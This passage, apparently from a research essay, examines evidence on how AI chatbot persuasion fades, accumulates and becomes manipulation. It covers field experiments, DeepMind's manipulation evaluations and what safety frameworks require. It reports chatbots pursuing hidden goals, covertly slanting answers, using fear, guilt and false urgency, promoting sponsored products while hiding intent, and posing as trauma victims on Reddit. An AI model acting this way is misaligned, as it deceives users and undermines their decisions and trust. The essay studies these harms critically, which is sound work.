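| Eventually | 16.7 | 6.7 |

If each conversation adds a points and a fraction r carries over, the effect just after the nth conversation is:

a + ar + ar² + … + arⁿ⁻¹ = a(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r)

As n grows, this approaches a/(1 − r), which here is 10/0.6 = 16.7 points. Just before the next conversation, it has faded to r times that, or 6.7 points. Most of the build-up happens in the first three months, and after that each conversation only replaces what has faded since the last one.

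The result depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

The formula assumes that every conversation adds the same amount. Later conversations may add less, because they may repeat earlier arguments and because the person is already closer to the end of the scale. With weekly conversations and the same rate of decay, the formula gives a total shift of more than 50 points, which is impossible for anyone who starts in the upper half of the scale.

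Political persuasion seems to fade quickly at first and slowly later. In one curve that fits the published follow-ups as well as any other, 14% of each effect never fades and the rest has a half-life of 18 days. On that curve, the effect would reach 29 points after a year of monthly conversations and keep rising by 1.4 points a month. A lasting part too small to matter much after one conversation would add up to a large effect after fifty, which is one reason to measure it more precisely.

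The assumption that nothing else changes may not hold. Opponents may answer, or the person may notice that the chatbot keeps returning to the same subject. Either could weaken the persuasion, while growing trust could strengthen it. During the first four weeks of the field experiment, before any arguments about a basic income, average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

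These figures assume that each person has a persuasive conversation every month. If each person instead has a 5% chance of one in any month, the average effect levels off at 5% of these figures, or about 0.8 points just after the month's conversations.

The weekly surveys in the field experiment were too imprecise to rule out that persuasion builds up. Velez and colleagues asked about a basic income in seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks and found no detectable effect in any of them, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD and no upward trend. But each estimate had a margin of error of almost 0.04 SD, so an effect that rose steadily from zero to the final 0.034 SD would have gone undetected.

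The researchers also looked for larger effects among people whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot more openings to persuade them. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third, but were no more persuaded. Again, the expected difference was tiny. If each persuasive conversation had added the same amount, the top third would have been ahead by about 0.03 SD, which this test could easily have missed. People averaged only 1.2 persuasive conversations in eight weeks, so the experiment hardly tested the effect of repetition.

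In Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026), *Talk2AI*, 770 Italian adults had four weekly conversations with the same model about the same subject, which was climate change, anxiety about maths or health misinformation. This is much closer to the schedule in the formula, but the researchers asked people after each conversation how far it had changed their views, instead of comparing their opinions with those of a control group. They also told the models to point out fallacies and gave participants prompts that encouraged them to argue back. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, so the data describe people willing to keep debating a chatbot. The conversations are useful for studying how people respond to repeated argument, but they can't show how much the effects add up.

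Older research provides some evidence that persuasion accumulates modestly. In the 2000 presidential race, the remaining effects of the first five weeks of advertising together were about as large as the effect of the sixth week's advertising. Under the formula, that would happen if about half of the effect carried over from each week to the next. But in the climate-change experiment, three messages persuaded people no more than one did. No study appears to have randomly assigned people to one or several full conversations with a persuasive chatbot and followed both groups for months.

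### When people notice bias

Repetition also gives people more chances to notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them. In the field experiment, people who used the stealth chatbot rated it 0.12 SD more biased and 0.13 SD more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that hidden persuasion hurts a company commercially, and that arguing more forcefully would hurt it more. The overt chat raised ratings of bias by 1.28 SD.

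The stealth group's willingness to continue was only 0.14 points lower on a five-point scale, and its trust in the platform and the number of messages it sent were about the same as in the other groups. Participants were paid for regular use, which may have kept them from leaving. They had also agreed to a study in which they might encounter persuasive information, so they may have been more alert to it than ordinary users.

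Noticing bias can weaken persuasion as well as put people off. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that tried to correct it. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT had learned from sources that favoured the other party, next to a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with this one, so the warning reduced the effect by 28% (interval 16% to 40%). A milder warning reduced it by 23%.

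The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who had read the strong warning wrote more in the conversation and argued back more. The warning worked on both Democrats and Republicans.

The true reduction may be somewhat larger than 28%. The researchers selected people who held a misconception and compared their answers before and after the conversation, so regression to the mean probably contributed to the fall in every group. If 0.2 points of the fall in each group would have happened without any conversation, the warning removed 0.34 of the 1.0 points due to the conversation, or 34%.

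About two-thirds of the effect remained even when people read a strong warning just before the conversation. A warning heard on the news a month earlier would probably do less. Knowing that the persuader is an AI seems to do nothing, since the chatbot in the first experiment by Chen and colleagues was equally persuasive whether it introduced itself as an AI or as a human. Warnings can also help people hold on to mistaken beliefs. The chatbot in the experiment with the warning was told to be truthful and defended the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it more kept more of their mistaken beliefs.

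### Is AI persuasion missing from the world?

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for visible effects of AI persuasion after the November midterms and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of that spending but lost heavily, and polls in key races had underestimated Democrats by about four points. Foreign influence operations have done no better. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they had spread.

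Tadepalli thinks experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", because participants have volunteered their attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also argues that getting people's attention is the hard part. This view fits the field experiment well. If it is right, better models will make little difference until people choose to listen to them.

The election results are weak evidence for it, however. Advertisements made with AI lack the back-and-forth that researchers have tested. Republicans might have lost by more without their AI advertisements, and polls go wrong for many reasons. The last polls would also have already reflected any persuasion that happened before them. The influence operations reached few people, so their failure doesn't show how persuasive they would have been with a larger audience.

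Campaign texting resembles the experiments more closely, because voters can reply and the AI answers them. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reported in October 2026 that a growing number of campaigns were trying it and that such systems can hold thousands of conversations a day. Response rates are low. Tadepalli cites a campaign in which 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. A group supporting a candidate in a Wisconsin judicial election told Wisconsin Public Radio that it had texted more than 1.1 million voters and that over 10,000, or about 1%, had responded. A consultant who sells the service put the rate at 5 to 10% in WNYC's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*.

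A response rate of 1% would be far too low for canvassers on foot, but 10,000 replies are still twenty times the number of conversations that 56 canvassers held in Miami. How much the text exchanges changed voters' views is unknown. People who reply to a political text are not typical voters, many of the exchanges may have been short, and nobody appears to have published a comparison with voters who got no text.

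In at least one case, AI seems to have persuaded people outside a survey. Researchers in Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where users ask others to challenge their opinions. According to Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users, sometimes by posing as a rape victim or a trauma counsellor. Linch nevertheless concludes from the lack of visible effects elsewhere that AI's overall persuasive ability is still below that of a typical professional. The forum's users had come looking for counterarguments, so the case fits the view that the main limit on AI persuasion is getting people's attention, but it also shows that the effect on people who do pay attention isn't confined to paid surveys.

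Alternatively, the opportunities for AI persuasion may only be beginning to appear. People consult chatbots about more and more of their lives, and the company that runs a chatbot can change its instructions for every user at once. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Users noticed because the claims were out of place. A company that wanted to avoid notice could slant answers only when users asked about politics.

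The main field experiment didn't test that strategy, because its chatbot had to bring up basic income itself. The social media experiment came closer, because people raised the subject at the researchers' request and the chatbot gave one-sided answers without announcing an aim. Its effect of 0.17 SD was five times that of eight weeks of passing remarks. An individual user would also find such a slant harder to spot than an irrelevant aside. Velez and colleagues point out that outside auditors could still detect it by repeatedly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers have become more political.

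## What fading and uniform effects imply about the risk of manipulation

If a company slanted its chatbot's answers on one subject, the average user's views would probably shift a little and then mostly return to what they were. Whether that makes manipulation a minor risk depends partly on what manipulation is, because some of its harm doesn't require a lasting change in anyone's views.

### How manipulation differs from other influence

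Suppose a campaigner wants a shopkeeper to sign a petition for the housing on the disused railway yard. He could try any of these:

- He shows her figures suggesting that the new residents would spend money in her shop. This is rational persuasion, because she can examine the reasons and reject them.
- He tells her, falsely, that the council will otherwise build a prison there. This is deception.
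- He tells her, truthfully, that every other shop in the street has signed and that the neighbours will see the list. This is manipulation without a lie. It works on her fear of standing out and has nothing to do with whether the housing is a good idea.
- He threatens to smash her window. This is coercion, which leaves her reasoning alone but makes refusing too costly.

Todd's *Manipulation* (2013) also treats manipulation as a way of influencing behaviour distinct from coercion and rational persuasion. Philosophers agree less about what manipulative tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, which describe manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. Each seems to leave something out. For example, an influential account defines manipulation as hidden influence, but most people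 would call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are easy to notice.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation broadly enough to cover most of these cases. The definition is influence that deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It includes deception as a special case.

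The DeepMind researchers also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the harm of trying to subvert someone's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm occurs if the attempt succeeds and leads to a belief or action that is bad for the person. For example, a chatbot that uses invented statistics to frighten someone into a useful medical check-up causes process harm, even though the outcome is good. If a chatbot honestly recommends a fund that then collapses, the customer loses money but there is no process harm.

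Only outcome harm can fade. The campaigner has still lied to the shopkeeper, even if she has forgotten the lie by spring. We therefore can't use evidence about how long persuasion lasts to determine how much process harm a chatbot does. But lawmakers may care mainly about outcomes. The European Union's AI Act, for example, prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

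### A flood of one-sided facts

The most persuasive political chatbots are hard to classify as either manipulative or legitimately persuasive. A chatbot might answer the shopkeeper's question about the housing with 37 claims in favour of it within a few minutes, about as many as the AI made per conversation in the comparison with expert humans. Nearly all of those claims could be true, with none mentioning the traffic.

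This could be called rational persuasion because she has received facts that she can check, and people accept the same one-sidedness from a barrister. But nobody can check 37 claims in the time it takes to read them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the possibility that choosing which accurate information to present can be manipulative.

The evidence on why such conversations work casts doubt on the charitable view that they persuade rationally. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of accurate claims explained 75% of the differences in persuasive effect between groups of persuaders, while the total number of claims explained 89%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with participants' sense of having learned a lot. By DeepMind's definition, rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny, and these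 results suggest that scrutiny filtered out very little. But people can think hard about a false claim and still believe it, and the data can't show whether participants did this or whether the conversations bypassed their reasoning.

Whether the shopkeeper knows the chatbot's aim probably matters more than how many claims it makes. If she knows that it is arguing for the housing, and it answers honestly when she asks about the drawbacks, it is behaving like an advocate. If it poses as a neutral adviser while hiding the drawbacks, it is manipulating her even if every claim is true.

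### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* is the broadest test so far of manipulation, as opposed to persuasion in general. It used Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

The researchers randomly assigned about a third of participants to each of three conditions. Under explicit steering, the model had a hidden goal and instructions to pursue it with specific manipulative techniques. Under non-explicit steering, it had the hidden goal but no instructions to use those techniques, and it was instructed not to deceive people or invent misinformation. The control group flipped over information cards instead of talking to an AI.

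Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of at least five exchanges. They then faced two decisions that they believed were real:

- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group.
- In the finance experiments, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small bonus on their choice.
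- In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements, such as a fast-acting sleeping tablet that left some users groggy and a gentler one. They could then ask to see a health adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

The campaign groups, funds and supplements were all fictitious, which the researchers revealed at the end.

The article reports odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds ratio of 4.76 for strengthened beliefs in finance, for example, corresponds to a rise from 17% of participants to 49%, or a little under three times as many. Converting the published counts to percentages gives this:

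| Outcome | Subject | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | Policy | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| | Finance | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| | Health | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Switched to the promoted side | Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| | Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| | Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Signed the petition or asked for an adviser | Policy | 40% | 39% | 34% |
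| | Finance | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| | Health | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Committed money | Policy | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| | Finance | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| | Health | 11% | 10% | 10% |

People count as "strengthened" if they were neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side, and then moved at least half of the remaining way to the end of the scale. Only people who started on the other side can count as "switched".

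In policy, both versions of the chatbot clearly beat the cards on beliefs and petitions, but not on donations. In finance, they beat the cards on beliefs and on money staked, but not on requests for advice. In health, neither version had a detectable effect on behaviour. Explicit steering made more people switch supplements than the cards did, and non-explicit steering strengthened fewer existing preferences than the cards did.

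The table shows how much more persuasive the chatbot was than the cards, which were also one-sided, so it doesn't show that people are three times as easy to manipulate about money as about politics. The finance cards hardly strengthened anyone's view, which made them easy to outperform. The health cards were written as reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, perhaps because of the model's safety training.

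The comparison between countries is weaker still. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, they were more likely to sign up for something or commit money, even though fewer strengthened their beliefs. But the researchers compared how often each outcome occurred in each country, pooling all three conditions. If Indians sign more petitions than Britons regardless of what they have just read, this comparison would find a difference even if the chatbot had the same effect on both. To find out whether AI moves people more in one country than in another, researchers need to compare each country's chatbot groups with its own control group.

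The researchers measured every outcome in the same session and report no follow-up. The experiments therefore give no information about fading.

### Manipulating more without persuading more

The DeepMind study also counted how often the model tried to manipulate people, which the researchers call propensity, as distinct from efficacy, its success in changing beliefs or behaviour. A second language model searched the policy conversations for eight techniques:

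- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- blaming or vilifying another group
- casting doubt on other sources of information
- casting doubt on the person's own perception
- pressure to conform
- false promises
- false urgency

At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

The instructions more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies, yet the two versions had almost the same effect on people's policy views, petitions and donations. People were less likely to do what the model urged in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, whereas vilifying a group and casting doubt on other sources were associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and the researchers didn't correct them for the number of comparisons. A model might also appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

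The evidence that propensity and efficacy are only weakly linked is good for policy, but weaker elsewhere. In finance and health, explicit steering changed some beliefs more than non-explicit steering, and the researchers did not count techniques in those domains. The model that counted techniques for policy was also right only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples, compared with about 95% on clear ones, and counting errors make any link look weaker.

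Shen and colleagues found a similar gap with other measures. They applied four published methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion to their 1,035 advice conversations. Of the nine resulting scores, only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated detectably with how far people's beliefs moved, and it accounted for about 2% of the variation.

A model's propensity to manipulate changes with the situation. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) tested models in 13,590 scenarios, including bargaining, sales and debate, and found no stable tendency to manipulate across settings. Models misrepresented future actions more when the scenario rewarded it, while how much they distorted facts depended most on the difficulty of the task. A model that rarely manipulates in debates might therefore do so often when selling.

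None of the eight techniques covers presenting someone with a large number of selected facts. A chatbot that overwhelmed the shopkeeper with true claims about housing could therefore have a propensity score of zero and still be the most persuasive chatbot.

### Small, similar, fading and therefore safe?

The case for not worrying much about AI manipulation runs roughly like this:

1. The effects of AI persuasion are small.
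2. They are similar across people.
3. They fade.
4. Therefore the risk of manipulation is low.

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* comes fairly close to arguing that fading and uniform effects make manipulation less of a risk, predicting that fears about AI and persuasion are likely to "outstrip reality". But that conclusion follows only if manipulation does harm mainly by durably changing average opinion, and most of the argument's problems come from this premise.

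#### Are the effects small?

The effects of AI persuasion are small across whole populations but not among people who have a persuasive conversation, and this difference is even clearer for actions than for opinions. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models ask British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another, compared with a conversation on a neutral topic.

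Shopping gives an even starker result. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a real catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles were secretly marked as sponsored. Of those using an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to promote sponsored books and 26.8% with a chatbot that only listed them first, so the persuasion made the difference rather than the chat format. When the researchers told the promoting chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 40.7%, but people almost never identified which books it was promoting.

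A defender of the premise can reply that signing a petition requires no sacrifice and that many readers would be happy with any of several novels. There is evidence for this. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, those who had talked to the persuasive chatbot kept the book about as often as everyone else. This shows that they liked the book they got, but they couldn't know whether they would have preferred one that the chatbot had talked them out of or never mentioned.

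So the effects are small mainly because few people have such conversations, and this could change without any model becoming more persuasive.

#### Are they similar across people?

For attitudes, the evidence mostly supports this premise at the level of large groups, though an average could hide a few very severe cases, as explained earlier. For actions, the premise looks doubtful. In an exploratory analysis of the petition experiments, attitudes changed most among people who didn't already support the cause, but the effect on signing was concentrated among people who did. If this pattern holds, a researcher who measured only attitudes would see little change in the people whom the chatbot had moved to act.

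Even if a chatbot affected everyone equally, that wouldn't be reassuring, because its effects would add up if it pushed everyone the same way, rather than largely cancelling out as random pushes would. Suppose a million people vote and candidate A would beat candidate B by 505,000 votes to 495,000. A chatbot that switches 6,000 of A's voters to B, or 0.6% of the electorate, makes B the winner by 501,000 to 499,000. This could happen without any voter being unusually gullible, and a survey experiment would need an enormous sample to detect a change of that size.

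The company that supplies the chatbot is best placed to do this. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in their comparison of AI with expert persuaders that giving both sides of a contest the same AI doesn't remove the supplier's influence, because the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for.

In many countries, outside auditors can expose such a slant and users can switch to a rival. Neither defence works well where one government controls all the available chatbots. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* makes an exception for this case, warning that a state that controls AI development could build its preferred narratives into the technology.

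#### Do they fade?

Fading effects mostly reduce the risk of manipulation, but an action can outlast the opinion that caused it. A voter can't take back a vote once a chatbot's argument stops seeming convincing, and a signature or a bank transfer also remains. The people who signed the petitions had to agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petitions, so a short-lived change of attitude gave that organisation a way to keep contacting them.

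Shen and colleagues say the seriousness of manipulation depends partly on whether the decision can be reversed, along with the person's vulnerability and any imbalance of power. But people who can reverse a decision don't always do so. After the book experiment, Salvi and colleagues told participants which titles had been sponsored and let them choose between the book and the dollar again. In the groups that had talked to a persuasive chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by only about 5 percentage points. The chatbot may have persuaded them for good, or they may just have wanted the book.

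Fading also matters less when persuasion comes just before the decision, as with the election-eve advertisements described earlier. Advertisers have to guess when a customer will decide, but people often consult a chatbot because they are about to make a decision. For example, someone who asks which pension fund to choose may choose one that afternoon.

Timing helps a persuader less in general elections. In the older field experiments, late campaign contact had almost no effect because voters had already heard from both sides. Someone making a purchase may not hear from a rival campaign.

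A persuader can also repeat a message before its effect fades, but repetition doesn't always help. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment in which researchers repeatedly showed 845 people messages about climate change. Repetition increased support for action among people inclined to trust scientific authority. Those inclined to distrust it found the messages harder to follow and more tiring, and became less supportive. This is evidence that persuasion doesn't always move everyone in the same direction. A chatbot could avoid some of the fatigue by varying its arguments, though the eight-week field experiment shows that it can be hard to get people to see even one.

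Nearly all the evidence on fading comes from conversations full of facts and arguments. Persuasion that works through fear, guilt or deference to authority might fade faster or more slowly. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) reports that people recovered most slowly from manipulative messages that invoked authority, but the study had only 120 participants, so its result needs confirming before it can be relied on.

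If the effects of AI persuasion fade, that reduces the risk of manipulation most when people have time to reconsider an opinion before acting on it, and little when they make a decision within an hour of the conversation.

### Persuasive in the laboratory and therefore dangerous?

The opposite argument is that AI changes beliefs and behaviour substantially in experiments, so the risk of manipulation is high. Even if the experimental results are correct, this conclusion needs at least four more premises: that many people have conversations like those in the experiments, that competing messages don't undo the effects, that the consequences last, and that the change is bad for the people concerned.

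The most serious obstacle is getting people to see the message. Tappin's essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. An ordinary message that everyone sees will therefore usually have more effect overall than a very persuasive one that few people see. By this reasoning, the persuasiveness that laboratory studies measure matters less than exposure.

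The companies behind popular chatbots already have an audience, but their users rarely bring up politics. By contrast, Salvi and colleagues cite estimates that 30 to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products. The assumption that manipulation would reach many people is therefore much more plausible for commercial manipulation than for political manipulation, which has received more attention.

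Competing messages are largely missing from the experiments. Participants hear one side and answer the questions a minute later, before they can hear objections from friends or the news. Even modest opposition can greatly reduce the effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that alerted people to a chatbot's manipulative tactics as they happened. Beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the chatbot's hidden aim without the interface and 3.3 points with it.

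That is a bigger reduction than any earlier warning achieved, and it suggests that people can resist manipulation if someone shows it to them as it happens. But a company that wants to manipulate its users won't supply the interface, so users would have to get it from somebody else. Vaguer disclosure may not be enough. In the book experiment, 55.5% of people chose a sponsored book even when those books were marked "Sponsored" and people had been warned in advance that the chatbot would promote some titles. That share was not clearly lower than without the label.

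People who make the alarming argument also tend to compare AI persuasion with no persuasion at all, when in ordinary life a conversation with a chatbot may replace an attack advertisement or a misleading post. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, much existing political advocacy is itself selective or misleading, so AI could be harmful by an absolute standard and still leave people better informed than they would have been without it.

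There is little direct evidence that AI persuasion has lasting consequences. The experiments involve a pound or a dollar, a free book or a signature, and the changes in attitude behind them shrink within months. But these experiments can't show that serious harm is rare, because researchers deliberately kept the stakes low. Shen and colleagues excluded scenarios with extreme harms to protect participants, and the DeepMind study didn't cover companionship, romance or mental health.

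DeepMind's measure of efficacy counts any movement towards the model's goal, whether or not it leaves people worse off. In some of the finance conversations, the goal was to get people to put more into the safer fund, and success there counted just as much as getting them to put more into the risky one. DeepMind calls the measure a proxy for harmful outcomes, which is reasonable if the goal is bad. On its own, the measure shows that a model can influence people, which is necessary for harm but not sufficient.

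### Counting changed decisions

Suppose a million people face a decision, and one in a hundred has a persuasive conversation about it. If these 10,000 people all decide that day, the conversation changes the choice of one in ten, or 1,000 people. If they all decide a month later, when 40% of the effect is left, it changes the choice of 400.

changed decisions = people × exposure × effect × retention

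- If everyone decides on the day of the conversation: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 1 = 1,000
- If everyone decides a month later: 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 400

If the decisions are spread evenly over the month and the effect fades at a constant rate, the total is about 650. The 40% comes from studies of attitudes, and applying it to choices is a guess, because nobody has measured how quickly an effect on a delayed choice shrinks.

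The next table varies exposure and retention. The last column uses a retention rate of 14%, the share of the effect on attitudes that remained after most of a year.

| Share who have the conversation | Decide the same day (100%) | A month later (40%) | Most of a year later (14%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 40 | 14 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 400 | 140 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 4,000 | 1,400 |
| 50% | 50,000 | 20,000 | 7,000 |

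In the formula, doubling either exposure or retention doubles the result, but exposure can realistically vary much more. Perfect retention would raise the one-month figure from 400 to 1,000, the most that better retention alone can achieve. Raising exposure from 1% to 10% would increase the figure from 400 to 4,000 with no change in retention. If persuasion reaches only one person in a thousand, it changes at most 100 decisions, however long it lasts. Over the ranges in the table, retention changes the result by a factor of about 7 and exposure by a factor of 500.

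The bottom row is the least realistic because exposure and effect are not independent. A company can reach half its users by slipping remarks into unrelated answers, but such remarks persuade far less than a conversation someone has chosen to have. If they changed one choice in 200 instead of one in ten, the number of changed choices would fall from 50,000 to 2,500.

The formula also leaves out opposing campaigns. If a rival reaches another 1% of people with an equally persuasive chatbot, 2,000 people in total decide differently on election day, but the result may be the same as it would have been without either campaign. If the chatbots manipulated people, the two campaigns together still did process harm to 20,000 people, including the 18,000 whose choices didn't change. The number of people harmed in this way doesn't depend on how quickly the effects fade.

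Counting decisions also treats them all as equally important. A thousand people who pick a different novel have lost very little. If one conversation in 10,000 leads someone to hand over their savings or stop taking a medicine, the original example includes one such decision, which may matter more than the other 999 combined.

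## When and on whom manipulation evaluations should measure effects

How many decisions a chatbot changes depends on when people decide and how many of them talk to it. Companies that test a new model for manipulation usually measure neither, and current rules don't require them to.

### What the rules require

The most detailed rules are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Companies can sign this voluntary code to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories commit to assessing their most advanced models for four risks, including harmful manipulation. The Code defines this as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large numbers of people or at those whose decisions have serious consequences. It gives special weight to long conversations and to influence that people can't reasonably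 detect.

Although the definition mentions behaviour, the Code doesn't require companies to measure it. They have to test a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects", so counting manipulative replies could be enough. The tests must be rigorous, for example by using large enough samples. They also need external validity, which the Code defines as being a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. The Code doesn't mention whether participants behave as they would in ordinary life, or whether any change in their beliefs lasts, for example for a month. It mentions vulnerable groups only in an optional list of ways to gather background information, such as web searches and expert interviews.

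Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company's policy on severe risks, has a threshold for manipulation that it labels exploratory. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts "over the course of interactions", and severe harm is likely to result. That wording could cover months of use, but the framework doesn't specify a period. DeepMind assesses a model before its first external release, and assesses later versions only if they are materially more capable.

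The framework recommends against very costly security for such models, partly on the assumption that manipulation would do its harm relatively slowly and society could defend itself. That may be true of a political campaign, but it is not true of fraud.

Google DeepMind says in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro that the framework focuses on outcome harms. The company's nine experiments went beyond the framework's requirements by including decisions about petitions and money, but they ended within a single session. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses, alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

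OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to DeepMind's policy, in April 2025. Persuasion had been one of four risks in the original version. The company said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and its investigations of misuse. The revised framework tracks only risks that meet certain criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. A change of opinion that fades would not meet this criterion, but an irreversible bank transfer could.

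In 2024, OpenAI also tested the voice version of GPT-4o on more than 3,800 people and surveyed them again a week later, which none of these documents requires. By then, the effect of a conversation was close to zero.

The 2025 versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had thresholds for weapons and automated AI research but none for persuasion. Anthropic has studied persuasion as research, including in a 2024 experiment where people rated their agreement right after reading an argument. Shen and colleagues cite that experiment as showing near-human persuasiveness on emerging policy topics. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the EU's Code, which commits them to assessing manipulation regardless of what their own policies cover.

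| Document | Follow-up required? | Subgroup results required? | Real behaviour required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No | No | No, though the definition of the risk includes behaviour |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | No | The threshold includes behaviour, but no particular test is required |
| OpenAI's framework since April 2025 | No, persuasion removed | No | No |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 versions | No, no persuasion threshold | No | No |

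### Matching the measurement to the harm

Manipulation evaluations should measure an effect at the time it would do harm, in the people who could suffer that harm. The correct delay for a follow-up therefore depends on the harm being studied.

| Possible harm | When to measure | Whom to test | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payment | Within minutes | People who manage their own money, with enough older people for a separate result | Whether they pay |
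| Changed vote | Election day | Likely voters, including undecided ones | Vote and turnout |
| Abandoned medicine | Every few weeks | People who take a regular medicine | Whether they keep taking it |
| Dependence on a chatbot | Repeatedly over months of use, and again after it ends | Regular users | Time spent with it, contact with other people |

For a fraud, a survey a month later would mostly miss the point, because the money is already gone. Abandoning a medicine is different because the harm can grow with every week that the person stays off it, so researchers need to know how long the change lasts. (They could not ethically test this with a medicine anyone needs, and would have to use a harmless substitute.)

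For a vote, the effect depends on how long before the election people have the conversation:

effect on the vote = sum over t of (share of conversations held t days before the vote × effect remaining after t days)

Suppose a conversation with a chatbot initially moves people by 10 points. On one of the curves that fit the political follow-ups, 14% of that effect lasts and the rest decays with a half-life of 18 days. If the conversations are spread evenly over the three months before an election, an average of 3.8 points remains on election day. If they all take place in the final week, the average is 8.9 points, so timing alone can more than double the same chatbot's effect.

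To measure how a chatbot influences people over a long relationship, researchers need to randomly assign them to a chatbot with a hidden aim or an ordinary one, let them use it for months, and compare the groups along the way. Velez and colleagues did this for eight weeks with weekly surveys. Measuring how long the effect of one conversation lasts is the wrong approach for such relationships. A study is too short if the gap between the groups is still growing when it ends.

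A rule based on a single retention figure would mislead even if it covered only one kind of harm. Suppose a regulator approves any chatbot that retains less than 20% of its effect after a month. Chatbot A moves people by 40 points, and 6 points remain after a month. Chatbot B moves them by 4 points, and 2 remain. A passes with 15% and B fails with 50%, although A's effect was larger both at first and after a month. A chatbot that persuades people to give away their savings but has no lasting effect on their opinions would also pass. An evaluation should therefore report the effect itself, in points or in changed decisions, when it matters.

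### What a delayed measurement costs

Small effects take far more people to detect. For two equal groups, the number needed in each is roughly:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the effect, σ is the standard deviation of people's answers, and the two numbers in brackets correspond to the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Because δ is squared, halving the effect quadruples the sample size needed.

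In the comparison with expert humans, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. Detecting the smaller effect takes (12.9 / 1.9)² ≈ 46 times as many people, other things equal. With a standard deviation of 25 points:

| What the study has to detect | People who must answer, both groups together |
|---|---|
| 12.9 points, right after the conversation | About 120 |
| 3.8 points, as in one of the one-month follow-ups | About 1,360 |
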